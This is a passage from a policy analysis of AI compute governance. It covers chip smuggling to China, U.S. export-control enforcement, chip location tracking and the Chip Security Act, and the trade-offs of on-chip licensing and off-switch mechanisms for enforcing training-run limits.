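Nvidia considers the problem much smaller. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found a negligible amount of diversion compared with the capacity China already had, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. That is a reasonable description if the company meant only the diversion prosecutors have proved. But the chips in public allegations alone amount to about a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates China bought legally or produced itself. Even if half of the allegations turned out to be false,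 the remaining eighth would be hard to call negligible. The same chips would be a little over 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, which may be closer to how Nvidia sees the problem, since it sells worldwide.

Nvidia's position has also shifted. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips ended up with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip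 smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Controls have apparently failed at the factory too, where they should be easiest to enforce. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Huawei designed these chips itself, and CNAS counts them separately from smuggled chips. Having only one or two manufacturers to monitor doesn't help much if they don't know who their customers are.

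### Investigations that take years

The largest prosecution so far is of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on towards China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth arrived, but Epoch AI interprets other passages as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Justice and Commerce Departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

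These cases show that investigators can sometimes reconstruct what happened, but mostly after the chips have gone. Late detection still has some value, because catching a regular smuggler can reveal earlier shipments and prevent later ones. But CNAS found that BIS had few resources to investigate smuggling. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

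Enforcement can be slow even when officials have a suspect. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents and the Singaporean authorities inspected Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The US government did not require suppliers to get a licence before selling restricted technology to Megaspeed until late November 2026, when it added the company to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

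A Malaysian subsidiary may have kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave permission.

The main evidence against Megaspeed is that it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. If the missing 50,000 went to China, they would provide as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s. They could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks if they were in one cluster and ran at the training speed that Sastry and colleagues assumed.

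A gap in the count does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of these chips reached China. According to Excélsior, The Wall Street Journal has reported that Megaspeed helped move about $12 billion worth of chips. Megaspeed's own reported purchases from Nvidia were less than $5 billion, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless it also handled equipment that others had bought.

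Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to the company after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). By early December, the department had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

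Neither the government nor Nvidia could say publicly where 50,000 processors were, even after two years, an inspection, a look at the manufacturer's records and a count of the hardware. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, as supporters of compute governance say, but the count is useful only if somebody makes it regularly and can insist on an explanation when the numbers don't match.

### Renting instead of buying

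A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without importing any. Export controls applied to shipments, so a company that could not buy Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips could rent time on them in a South-East Asian data centre, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). This was generally legal, so better customs enforcement would not have closed the gap.

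The smuggling estimates exclude rented chips, so they understate how much American computing power Chinese developers can use. The amount they rent may be large. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas.

BIS tried to close the gap on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send restricted chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The limit applies across linked data centres. Data centres must check who owns their customers, and those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial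 recommender systems, which pick the products and posts that shops and social media show their users, are exempt.

At the training speed used above, 750 H100s would take about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore restricts the training of large new models much more than fine-tuning or ordinary use.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls when it decides on licence applications.

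It is too early to know whether the new limits work. They depend on data centres finding out who their customers really are, which takes legal and accounting work more than engineering. The Tech Portal reports that Chinese AI companies had also tried to reserve capacity overseas before the rule arrived, which suggests that they expected it to have some effect and could not easily get the same computing power at home.

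### From paperwork to tracking

Ordinary export controls track chips through invoices and customs forms, which don't help when someone falsifies them. The government and Nvidia are now moving towards technical checks on where chips are after delivery.

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that collects information about processors, including their location, through a small program the customer installs on its servers. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is neither a satellite tracker inside the chip nor a remote off-switch. It was voluntary at first. By early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly required it of South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, but did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

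On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool to verify their chips for government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

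Fleet Intelligence still covers perhaps 1 per cent of the chips in use, as Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. The tool also relies on customers to run it, and smugglers have no reason to do so. The useful signal is therefore often a chip that stops reporting, and somebody then has to find out whether it has moved, broken down or lost its connection.

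The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind compulsory. It would require location verification for advanced chips and make chipmakers report credible evidence of diversion to the government. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the federal government $12 million up to 2031. It had not become law by the time of Huang's testimony, but it had support in both parties, and some lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill.

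The bill does not require a single technology. According to Infobae, exporters could use site inspections, sworn statements, or a signal that a chip sends when it connects. In September 2026, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared such methods and found the signal cheapest. MIT Technology Review considers it the hardest to evade. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) names the report's researchers as Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

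An earlier estimate also suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, expected a worldwide system to need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most 0.5 per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that a chip's approximate location can't be checked, though a compulsory system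 would have to work with less cooperative owners.

Other objections are about what tracking might lead to. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* presents the view of ITI, a technology industry group, that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". ITI fears that foreign customers would distrust American chips if cloud companies might have to report what those chips were doing. This concern is reasonable for a broader law, but checking only a chip's location would not reveal what a customer was using it for.

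Tracking can locate a chip but cannot disable it. If a chip turns up in a prohibited country, officials can question the exporter, stop further sales and prosecute anyone within reach, but the new owner can keep using the chip. Selling it is not illegal in China. Tracking therefore deters companies that want to keep buying chips much more than it deters anyone who needs only one large shipment.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would go beyond finding diverted chips to blocking their use, much as Petrie's proposed off-switches would. But Ansari classed hardware off-switches as needing further research, so Congress could pass such a law well before anyone had shown that the chips could enforce it against a determined owner.

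### What would count as success

Some restricted chips have reached China, so the controls have failed if success means stopping every one. Few laws would meet that standard, and supporters of the controls can reasonably ask for a less strict one.

The controls could instead succeed by making computing power more expensive, and there is some evidence that they have raised prices. Epoch AI says that smuggled servers may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and in one reported deal, servers originally worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. At twice the price, a developer with a fixed budget gets half as many chips. But if training efficiency improves threefold a year, the developer can make up the difference in less than eight months. The effect on prices was also uneven. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article which found that Nvidia's AI chips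 cost less to rent in China than in the United States.

Delay is a better measure for governments that want time to prepare. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or less than a tenth of the world's total. Smuggling had increased China's computing power by roughly half. If a developer's computing needs grow fourfold a year, they take about four months to grow by that much. Epoch AI's range gives about two to seven months. By this rough estimate, smuggling took months rather than years off whatever delay the controls caused. The estimate leaves out rented chips, which could shorten the delay further.

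Nobody knows how long the delay would have been without smuggling, because nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market. The quality of their models does not settle the question either. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, and a critic can fairly say that their four-month gap to the frontier is a poor result for four years of controls.

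Yet the models don't show that Chinese developers can do without American chips. Of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS. Asianet Newsable reports that a House committee concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese developers may therefore owe their good models as much to chips obtained despite the controls as to skill at working with less computing power. They may also have distilled American models, which export controls on chips wouldn't stop.

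Tighter enforcement would lengthen the delay if leaks explain the Chinese models' progress, but it would achieve less each year if better methods do. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much computation each leading Chinese model used and where its developer got it. Developers have good reason not to publish that while it might incriminate a supplier.

### A rival that never agreed

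China never accepted the export controls on chips. Its government has no duty to help inspectors, and many of its companies want the chips for ordinary business. Most proposals for international compute governance assume instead that states have accepted a common safety rule and agreed to let others verify it. An owner who could not account for 50,000 processors would then be breaking an agreement its own government had signed. That government might still help the owner cheat, and we can't estimate how often this would happen from the record of export controls.

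Smuggling might also be less profitable under a safety agreement. If a company could buy chips openly in return for accepting monitoring, it would have little reason to pay a smuggler twice the price, though a developer planning a banned training run still would. Experience with export controls is weak evidence of how many such developers there would be, because the controls affect both buyers who want forbidden abilities and a much larger number who want more computing power for chatbots and advertising.

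Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. That hardly matters to a government trying to keep its companies ahead, but it matters a great deal to one trying to enforce a later agreement to limit training, because the chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days if they were all in one place. They are probably spread among many owners, most of whom have no plans for such a run, but inspectors would have to find the chips to be confident of that. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse.

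## Does building controls early keep options open or close them?

Barnett wants governments to act before they lose the ability to restrict AI. Critics of chip controls fear that once millions of chips contain a way to track or disable them, officials may refuse to give up that power even if the danger never appears. Both sides worry about mistakes that are hard to undo. Comparing these risks depends on how long the hardware would take to arrive and what would be left of it if it proved unnecessary.

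### How long the hardware would take

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading chip companies would need at least 18 months, and perhaps four years, to make controls inside AI chips secure enough to rely on. Ansari reports that the same researchers estimated secure chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. The table adds the two periods for different starting dates.

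| Work starts | Chips ready | Chips widespread |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Mid-2025 to early 2028 | Mid-2029 to early 2032 |
| December 2026 | Mid-2028 to late 2030 | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |
| December 2028 | Mid-2030 to late 2032 | Mid-2034 to late 2036 |

A programme begun now would therefore take five and a half to eight years. That estimate comes from supporters of the idea, including Onni Aarne, who also co-wrote the flexHEG reports. Little of the time since 2024 can be subtracted from the estimate, because on-chip metering still had no working prototype when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026.

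Even at the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, training a model with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP by mid-2032. About 90 H100s could do that in 100 days. By late 2034, one server with eight H100s could train a model with the same ability in two and a half months. A programme that starts now is therefore too late to keep control of abilities that already exist, but it could preserve some control over the largest models of the 2030s.

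The lead time is still a reason to start early. If a government starts now and changes its mind in 2028, it loses what it has spent on research, but it cannot recover the two years if it waits until then to start.

Some partial measures could be ready sooner. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes staggered deadlines because location checks based on signal delay could use functions that advanced chips already have, while other mechanisms may need years of research. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, a firmware update might add licensing within a year to some existing chips that have certain fairly common security features. These early versions would be easier to defeat, so they suit cooperative owners better than hostile states.

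### Chips that are already in use

A new security feature does not change chips bought before it existed, and Gomes expects those chips to run for years with few or no guarantees.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips, about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, doubles every year. By mid-2028, the earliest date for secure chips, there would be about 125 million without the security feature. If every chip made after that were secure, the older chips would be half of the total after one year and a sixteenth after four. That fits the estimate that secure chips would take four years to spread.

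But the older chips would still exist, apart from those that had worn out. If someone gathered one per cent of them in one place, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Each year of delay would double the number of older chips.

Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census based on chipmakers' records, then recalling some older chips to add the security hardware. They would require owners to register even fairly small amounts of data-centre hardware, because a register costs little and makes it easier to extend oversight later. They expect high coverage, since a few multinational companies own most of these chips. But they accept that a government could make its companies falsify their records, and that nobody could prove that a state has no secret data centre.

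A government might also claim that some of its chips had been lost. If those chips needed licences, other countries could restore confidence by refusing to renew the licences. This would not work for chips sold before licensing began.

### Who can switch off a chip

Whoever signs a chip's operating licence can stop the chip. If the American government held the only signing key, it could disable another country's data centres during a trade dispute, or threaten to do so to win concessions. It could also pressure an American company that had displeased the president. Even a buyer who thinks this unlikely might still worry about it, because the chips may be in use for longer than the current government is in office.

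The usual remedy is to require several governments to agree before stopping a chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip might accept a licence from any one of a group of major states. If the group had five members, the chip would stop only if all five refused. This would protect well against one hostile government, but a single government friendly to a violator could keep the violator's chips running.

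Changing the rules raises a similar difficulty. If every member has to approve a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Majority voting is faster but lets the majority impose rules that the minority opposes. Suppose there are nine votes in total and a change needs six. A state with four votes can block a change alone, but if it has only three, the others could vote to slow down a type of chip used mainly in that country. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, and suggest that smaller states could share one.

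Shared approval makes abuse harder, but also makes it harder to respond quickly to a new danger, which was one of the main reasons for wanting flexible hardware. A flexHEG could install a new rule within months, but only after rival governments had agreed on it.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a more alarming failure. One state might secretly free its own chips from the rules, then veto any change that would help its rivals, which would still be bound. They think this could make automatic enforcement unacceptable to important states. They expect an agreement that only verifies compliance to be more stable, because countries that detect cheating can stop complying at once.

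### Privacy inside and outside the chip

Owners of AI chips have good reason to keep details of how they train their models from competitors and governments. CNAS says chip controls do not require secret monitoring, because the hardware could verify an owner's claims without exposing code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that some of these functions could help owners protect their weights and training data from theft.

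Aarne and Petrie stress that owners would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. But CNAS suggests that an authority could use operating licences against owners who refused a legally required check. Their chips could then stop working, so the right to refuse would give them little protection.

The system around the chip would be more intrusive than the chip. Aarne and Petrie want registers of chips, data centres and chip factories, with random inspections of all three. Cameras might monitor the machines, and owners might have to explain why a chip had been turned off. Factory workers would undergo background checks. Intelligence agencies would probably watch rival countries' AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggested a secret project. Privacy-preserving reports could protect a company's training methods quite well, but they wouldn't protect researchers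 from this surveillance.

Aarne and Petrie point out that some of this would happen anyway if governments came to regard AI as comparable to nuclear weapons. Their argument is reasonable for that future, but it does not apply if the danger fades and officials keep the cameras and registers.

### One weakness in millions of chips

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers by creating a single point of failure. The statement cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read encrypted messages. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence made people trust the technology less.

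The comparison with Clipper is a stronger argument against remote shutdown than against location checks. A stolen licensing key could give an attacker influence over every chip that relied on it, much as a stolen Clipper key would have exposed private messages. A location check gives a thief much less to exploit. Still, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would weaken the systems that use the chips, but security specialists cited by TRT World think engineers can build the checks without harming security or confidentiality.

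Whether a flaw would be permanent, as Nvidia fears, depends on where in the chip it is. CNAS wants chips to be unable to run outdated firmware, so a manufacturer that found a firmware flaw could make every owner install the fix. But Ansari notes that in Petrie's off-switch design, the public keys used to check licences are stored in read-only memory. If someone stole one of the matching private keys, no update could replace its public key.

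Publishing the design would let outsiders look for mistakes before anyone relied on it, but it might not satisfy a suspicious government. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, although both were public. They think rival states may have to design parts of the device together and justify every choice.

A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one finished device in 1,000. Inspectors would then have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device if the factory had secretly altered 1,000, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it had altered 100.

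Two countries that couldn't agree on one design could each supply a security processor, and the chip would run only when both gave the same output. If one country exploited a secret weakness in its own processor, the outputs would differ and the chip would stop. Aarne and Petrie imagine this raising the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. But a fault in either processor could also stop the chip, so the arrangement would reduce the risk of sabotage while increasing the risk of breakdown.

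### Expiry dates that lock the chip

Controls with no stated goal can continue indefinitely because nobody can show that they have succeeded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), published more than three years after the first broad rule, says that the United States had not yet decided what its chip controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success.

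Legislators can give a law an expiry date, so that its restrictions end unless the legislature renews them. Expiry has the opposite effect in the basic flexHEG design, because the chips lock down if the governments fail to approve the next regular update. This prevents owners from avoiding new rules by keeping old firmware, but a deadlock between the governments leaves everyone more restricted.

Aarne and Petrie would let some of the governments extend the existing rules during a disagreement. If one signature were enough, a government could secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones. If a majority had to sign and there were only three members, two of them could threaten to let the third's chips lock down. In either case, the regime would continue under the old rules until the members agreed to loosen them.

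Another option is a ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter. Designers could do this by making updates voluntary, since owners would reject any that reduced their freedom. A ratchet would reassure people who feared growing control, but it would stop officials from adding a restriction if a new danger appeared, or forcing owners to repair a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think it might suit the period after a major accident, when governments could begin with very strict limits and relax them as they learned more.

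A "bill of rights" that would always allow harmless uses could also limit abuse, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be too difficult for early versions. Buyers of those versions would need to trust the signatories more than later buyers would.

### Suspicion before any switch exists

The controversy over Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that a control can reduce trust before anyone uses it. At the end of July 2025, shortly after the United States again allowed the chip's sale to China, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips.

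Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the "No Backdoors" statement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published it in English and Chinese and urged American lawmakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips. Nvidia had a commercial interest in satisfying both audiences, so the statement is better evidence of what the company feared losing than of how risky a well-designed mechanism would be.

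The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for two months by then, which may have made the accusation more believable. But the regulator also had its own reasons to discourage Chinese companies from relying on American chips, so a completely open design might not have changed its mind.

Other buyers may react differently. A cloud company in Malaysia might accept location checks if they made it easier to get Nvidia's newest chips. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that checks would let the United States export more chips, while broad restrictions "drive demand for Chinese alternatives". The H20 dispute is some evidence that this approach would not work in China, but it is little guide to how countries that are not building a rival chip industry would respond.

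### What drives China's own chip industry

Controls could destroy the choke point they depend on if they lead China to make its own advanced chips. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated enough for hardware governance any longer than it takes to develop and spread the mechanisms. A foreign manufacturer would not be obliged to add an American off-switch, and a shared safety rule would then need China's consent.

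Some analysts blame the controls for speeding this up. CNAS warned in 2024 that far-reaching restrictions could drive American companies out of chip supply chains. The argument is that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else, and its orders help domestic manufacturers improve.

Others think China would have invested anyway. Janet Egan, also of CNAS, rejects the idea that selling chips can keep China dependent on American technology. The Chinese government set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad controls. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, well beyond the 14- to 16-nanometre level the controls targeted. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactured the processor, used older machines and a technique that TSMC had once used. Such a process takes years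 to develop, so SMIC had probably started well before the October 2022 controls.

The controls may still have had an effect. The national fund raised its largest round in 2024, after the controls began, and earlier American restrictions on Huawei could have encouraged the work behind the 2023 phone. The timing is equally consistent with the controls speeding up an old policy and with that policy growing anyway.

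China's treatment of imports is more informative. It restricted the H20 after the United States had lifted its own restriction, so it was evidently willing to forgo chips it could have bought. In January 2026 it allowed three large technology companies to buy the more powerful H200. According to a Washington Examiner caption citing Reuters, Beijing was balancing its need for AI against the growth of its own industry. Replacing imports with domestic chips therefore seems to be a goal in itself, though China pursues it partly because it fears another American ban.

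Researchers could learn more by comparing Chinese investment in chips that the United States restricted with investment in chips it did not, before and after 2022. If spending on the restricted chips rose much faster, the controls probably caused some of the increase. But this would be evidence about bans, not about how buyers respond to chips they can purchase freely but that contain a monitoring device.

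### Narrow designs and broad ones

Some of these objections are weaker if the mechanism can do only one thing. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND had a fairly narrow purpose in a January 2024 working paper. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they discussed two mechanisms for limiting how people use powerful American chips, with the aim of exempting chips from export controls that would otherwise apply. Buyers would gain something from accepting such a mechanism because it would replace a restriction on sales.

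Two designs listed by rebuilding.tech show what a government gives up by keeping a mechanism narrow. A manufacturer could sell chips in fixed sets with slow connections to other chips, making them less useful for training large models. Nobody would hold a key that controls the chips after the sale, and the chips would not send reports. But officials could not tighten the limit if developers learned to train over slower connections, or remove it if the danger turned out not to be real. A licensing system would allow both, but it would give someone continuing authority over the chips.

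Broad designs are therefore more robust than narrow ones to wrong forecasts about AI, but less robust to bad governments. Which design is more robust overall depends on which problem a person thinks is more likely, and people don't agree on the odds of either.

A narrow design can also apply to a narrow range of chips. Nvidia objects that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars. CNAS would apply controls mainly to data-centre AI chips, which would leave most of that equipment alone but would still affect a hospital that rents computing power from a data centre. But CNAS says limited mechanisms on consumer graphics chips may be useful if the government restricts exports of those chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips, partly because so many unrestricted ones are already in people's homes.

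### Whether unused controls stay unused

CNAS writes that once the control features are in the chips, they "need not be used immediately". This option-value argument assumes that officials can leave a power unused until they have a good reason to use it.

Nvidia's location software gives some reason for doubt. In late 2025, Nvidia described it as a way for customers to monitor the health and inventory of their processors, according to TRT World. Only a year later, its chief executive presented the software, Fleet Intelligence, to the Senate as a way to "detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Global Times, 2026), and by then it was no longer optional for everyone. The change may have been justified.

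Some plans also include expansion from the start. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes a version of the bill that would require location checks within 180 days and then phase in stronger protections. A House committee approved its version 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. One of the bill's sponsors already plans to propose compulsory operating licences in 2027.

Governments sometimes give up controls, as the Trump administration did with the diffusion rule and the H20 restriction. A June 2026 chip amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would begin with an assessment, public consultation and incentives for industry. But while a withdrawn export rule leaves nothing in the chip, a dormant off-switch would remain for as long as the hardware worked, and a later government could activate it without building anything.

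Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that some government uses a dormant power for a purpose its designers did not intend. Over eight years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 57 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, and requiring several states to approve any use could make the real chance much lower. Still, the promise to leave the power unused has to hold every year, and a single emergency could lead officials to break it.

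### Steps that both sides could accept

A government can build the capacity without using it by paying for designs and prototypes, or it can go further and put the finished mechanism into every new chip but leave it switched off.

| Stage | Time saved if the danger comes | What remains if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Research, prototypes and public testing | 18 months to 4 years | Designs that nobody has to use |
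| Dormant controls in all new chips | About 4 years more | A means of control in most of the world's AI chips |
| Active controls | No further time, but officials can enforce rules at once | An authority with staff, powers and reasons to keep them |

Research has the most support on both sides because a government can stop paying for it at any time. CNAS proposes a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. The prize would also benefit customers who have no interest in AI governance. CNAS (2024) later recommended direct funding and partnerships with industry. Opponents of off-switches could support security tests of the hardware, if only because bad results would strengthen their case.

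A register of large collections of AI chips is another cheap step. It would help with older chips, which new mechanisms can't reach, and a government could limit what it records and set a date for deleting it. People who distrust registers would want those limits in law. Nvidia accepts optional software if customers know about it and agree to it, and attestation could also be optional, for owners who want to prove something about their own chips.

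Conditional export licences are harder to classify. CNAS suggests exempting chips from new restrictions if they contain approved security features. The exemption would reward companies for adding the features without banning chips that lack them, but a company that depends on foreign customers might feel it had no real choice but to add them. A pilot with a few willing buyers would be easier to reverse than an exemption that the whole industry came to rely on.

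Critics could not accept compulsory off-switches, a signing key held by one government or controls on consumer chips. They probably could not accept dormant controls in all new chips either, since buyers would have to trust every future signatory. Research alone cannot satisfy supporters, because if a serious danger appeared the day after engineers finished a secure design, governments would still need about four years to get that design into enough chips.

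## How the three approaches depend on one another

Even if every data centre had secure chips, somebody would have to decide what the chips should block, usually based on what testers had found in a model. Regulators and testers also depend on the other approaches. A regulator can't stop a dangerous training run without knowing that it exists, and a tester needs a right to see the model.

### One rule from start to finish

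A government could ban training runs above a set size, say 10^26 FLOP, unless the model passes an approved safety test. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the limit has to work as a checkpoint. The developer may train up to it, but must then stop, submit the partly trained model for testing, and continue only if the model passes.

Choosing a compute threshold is an institutional decision, made by a legislature or agency, but a sensible choice depends on what testers have found in earlier models trained with about that much compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, distinguishes checking compliance with a technical rule from knowing whether the rule achieves its purpose. For example, inspectors might prove that every training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without showing that the limit made anyone safer.

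Next, someone has to measure the computation. If the developer rents 20,000 H100s and trains at the speed assumed earlier, it will reach the threshold after about 193 days, and the cloud company can use its rental records to track the developer's progress. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold. A warning at the halfway point would come after 96 days and give the regulator three months to arrange a test.

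None of this needs a special function in the chip. But it doesn't cover developers that own their chips, and if a customer uses several cloud companies, those companies have to share their records. Ansari notes that no jurisdiction has yet set up an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

Approved testers then examine the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Their result is useful only if they tested the same model the developer is training. An evaluator working inside the company could confirm this. A signed record from the chips could also confirm it, in which case a hardware mechanism would support a model-level test.

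Finally, someone has to act if the developer carries on without a test. A regulator can impose a fine, a court can order the company to stop, and a cloud company can suspend the account the same day. Under a treaty, other governments would have to respond. Gomes suggests starting with compulsory corrections and closer monitoring, then withdrawing the developer's certification if violations continue. The worst cases would go to an international body, whose members could restrict exports to the offender.

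| Part of the rule | Who or what provides it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A size limit | Legislators or treaty members, using results from model tests | Nobody knows which runs need a test |
| A measure of computation | Company and cloud records, inspectors or chip meters | Developers decide for themselves whether the rule applies |
| A safety test | Approved testers with access to the model | The rule becomes a ban on large runs or a formality |
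| A link between the test and the run | Evaluators inside the company or signed chip records | A developer can pass the test with a different model |
| A response to violations | Regulators, courts and cloud companies, or other states | Officials watch the run continue |

A regulator may never find conclusive evidence of a violation, because a guilty developer can refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal itself as a violation, and note that nuclear inspectors may presume that a state which refuses has something to hide. The law or treaty has to define refusal as a violation in advance, or the developer can argue that it only declined a request.

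### The same rule in four settings

Ansari rated how well 20 hardware mechanisms would suit four settings: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a treaty among many states, and self-regulation by industry. The table shows the highest-rated mechanisms.

| Setting | Best-suited mechanisms | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud records, customer identity checks, workload classification, attestation, compute licences | The regulator's authority ends at the border |
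| Bilateral agreement | Location checks, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment, remote disablement | Neither state will want the other to control its chips alone |
| Multilateral treaty | On-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEG, inspections, off-switches, supply-chain controls | Most of the hardware still needs research |
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud records, attestation, access control by cloud companies, compute licences as internal policy | Companies can opt out |

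A single country could enforce most of the 10^26 rule with the tools in the first row. Ansari describes all of them as available now or in the near term, but also rates attestation of what a chip is running as still needing research. Without attestation, a regulator could send inspectors to examine the developer's records.

The same rule would be much harder to enforce between the United States and China, because neither could rely on records from the other's companies. Ansari therefore rates chip meters and proof of training higher for treaties than for domestic use. Under self-regulation, a company could adopt the rule immediately, but it would choose the limit and the tester, and nobody could punish it for abandoning the rule.

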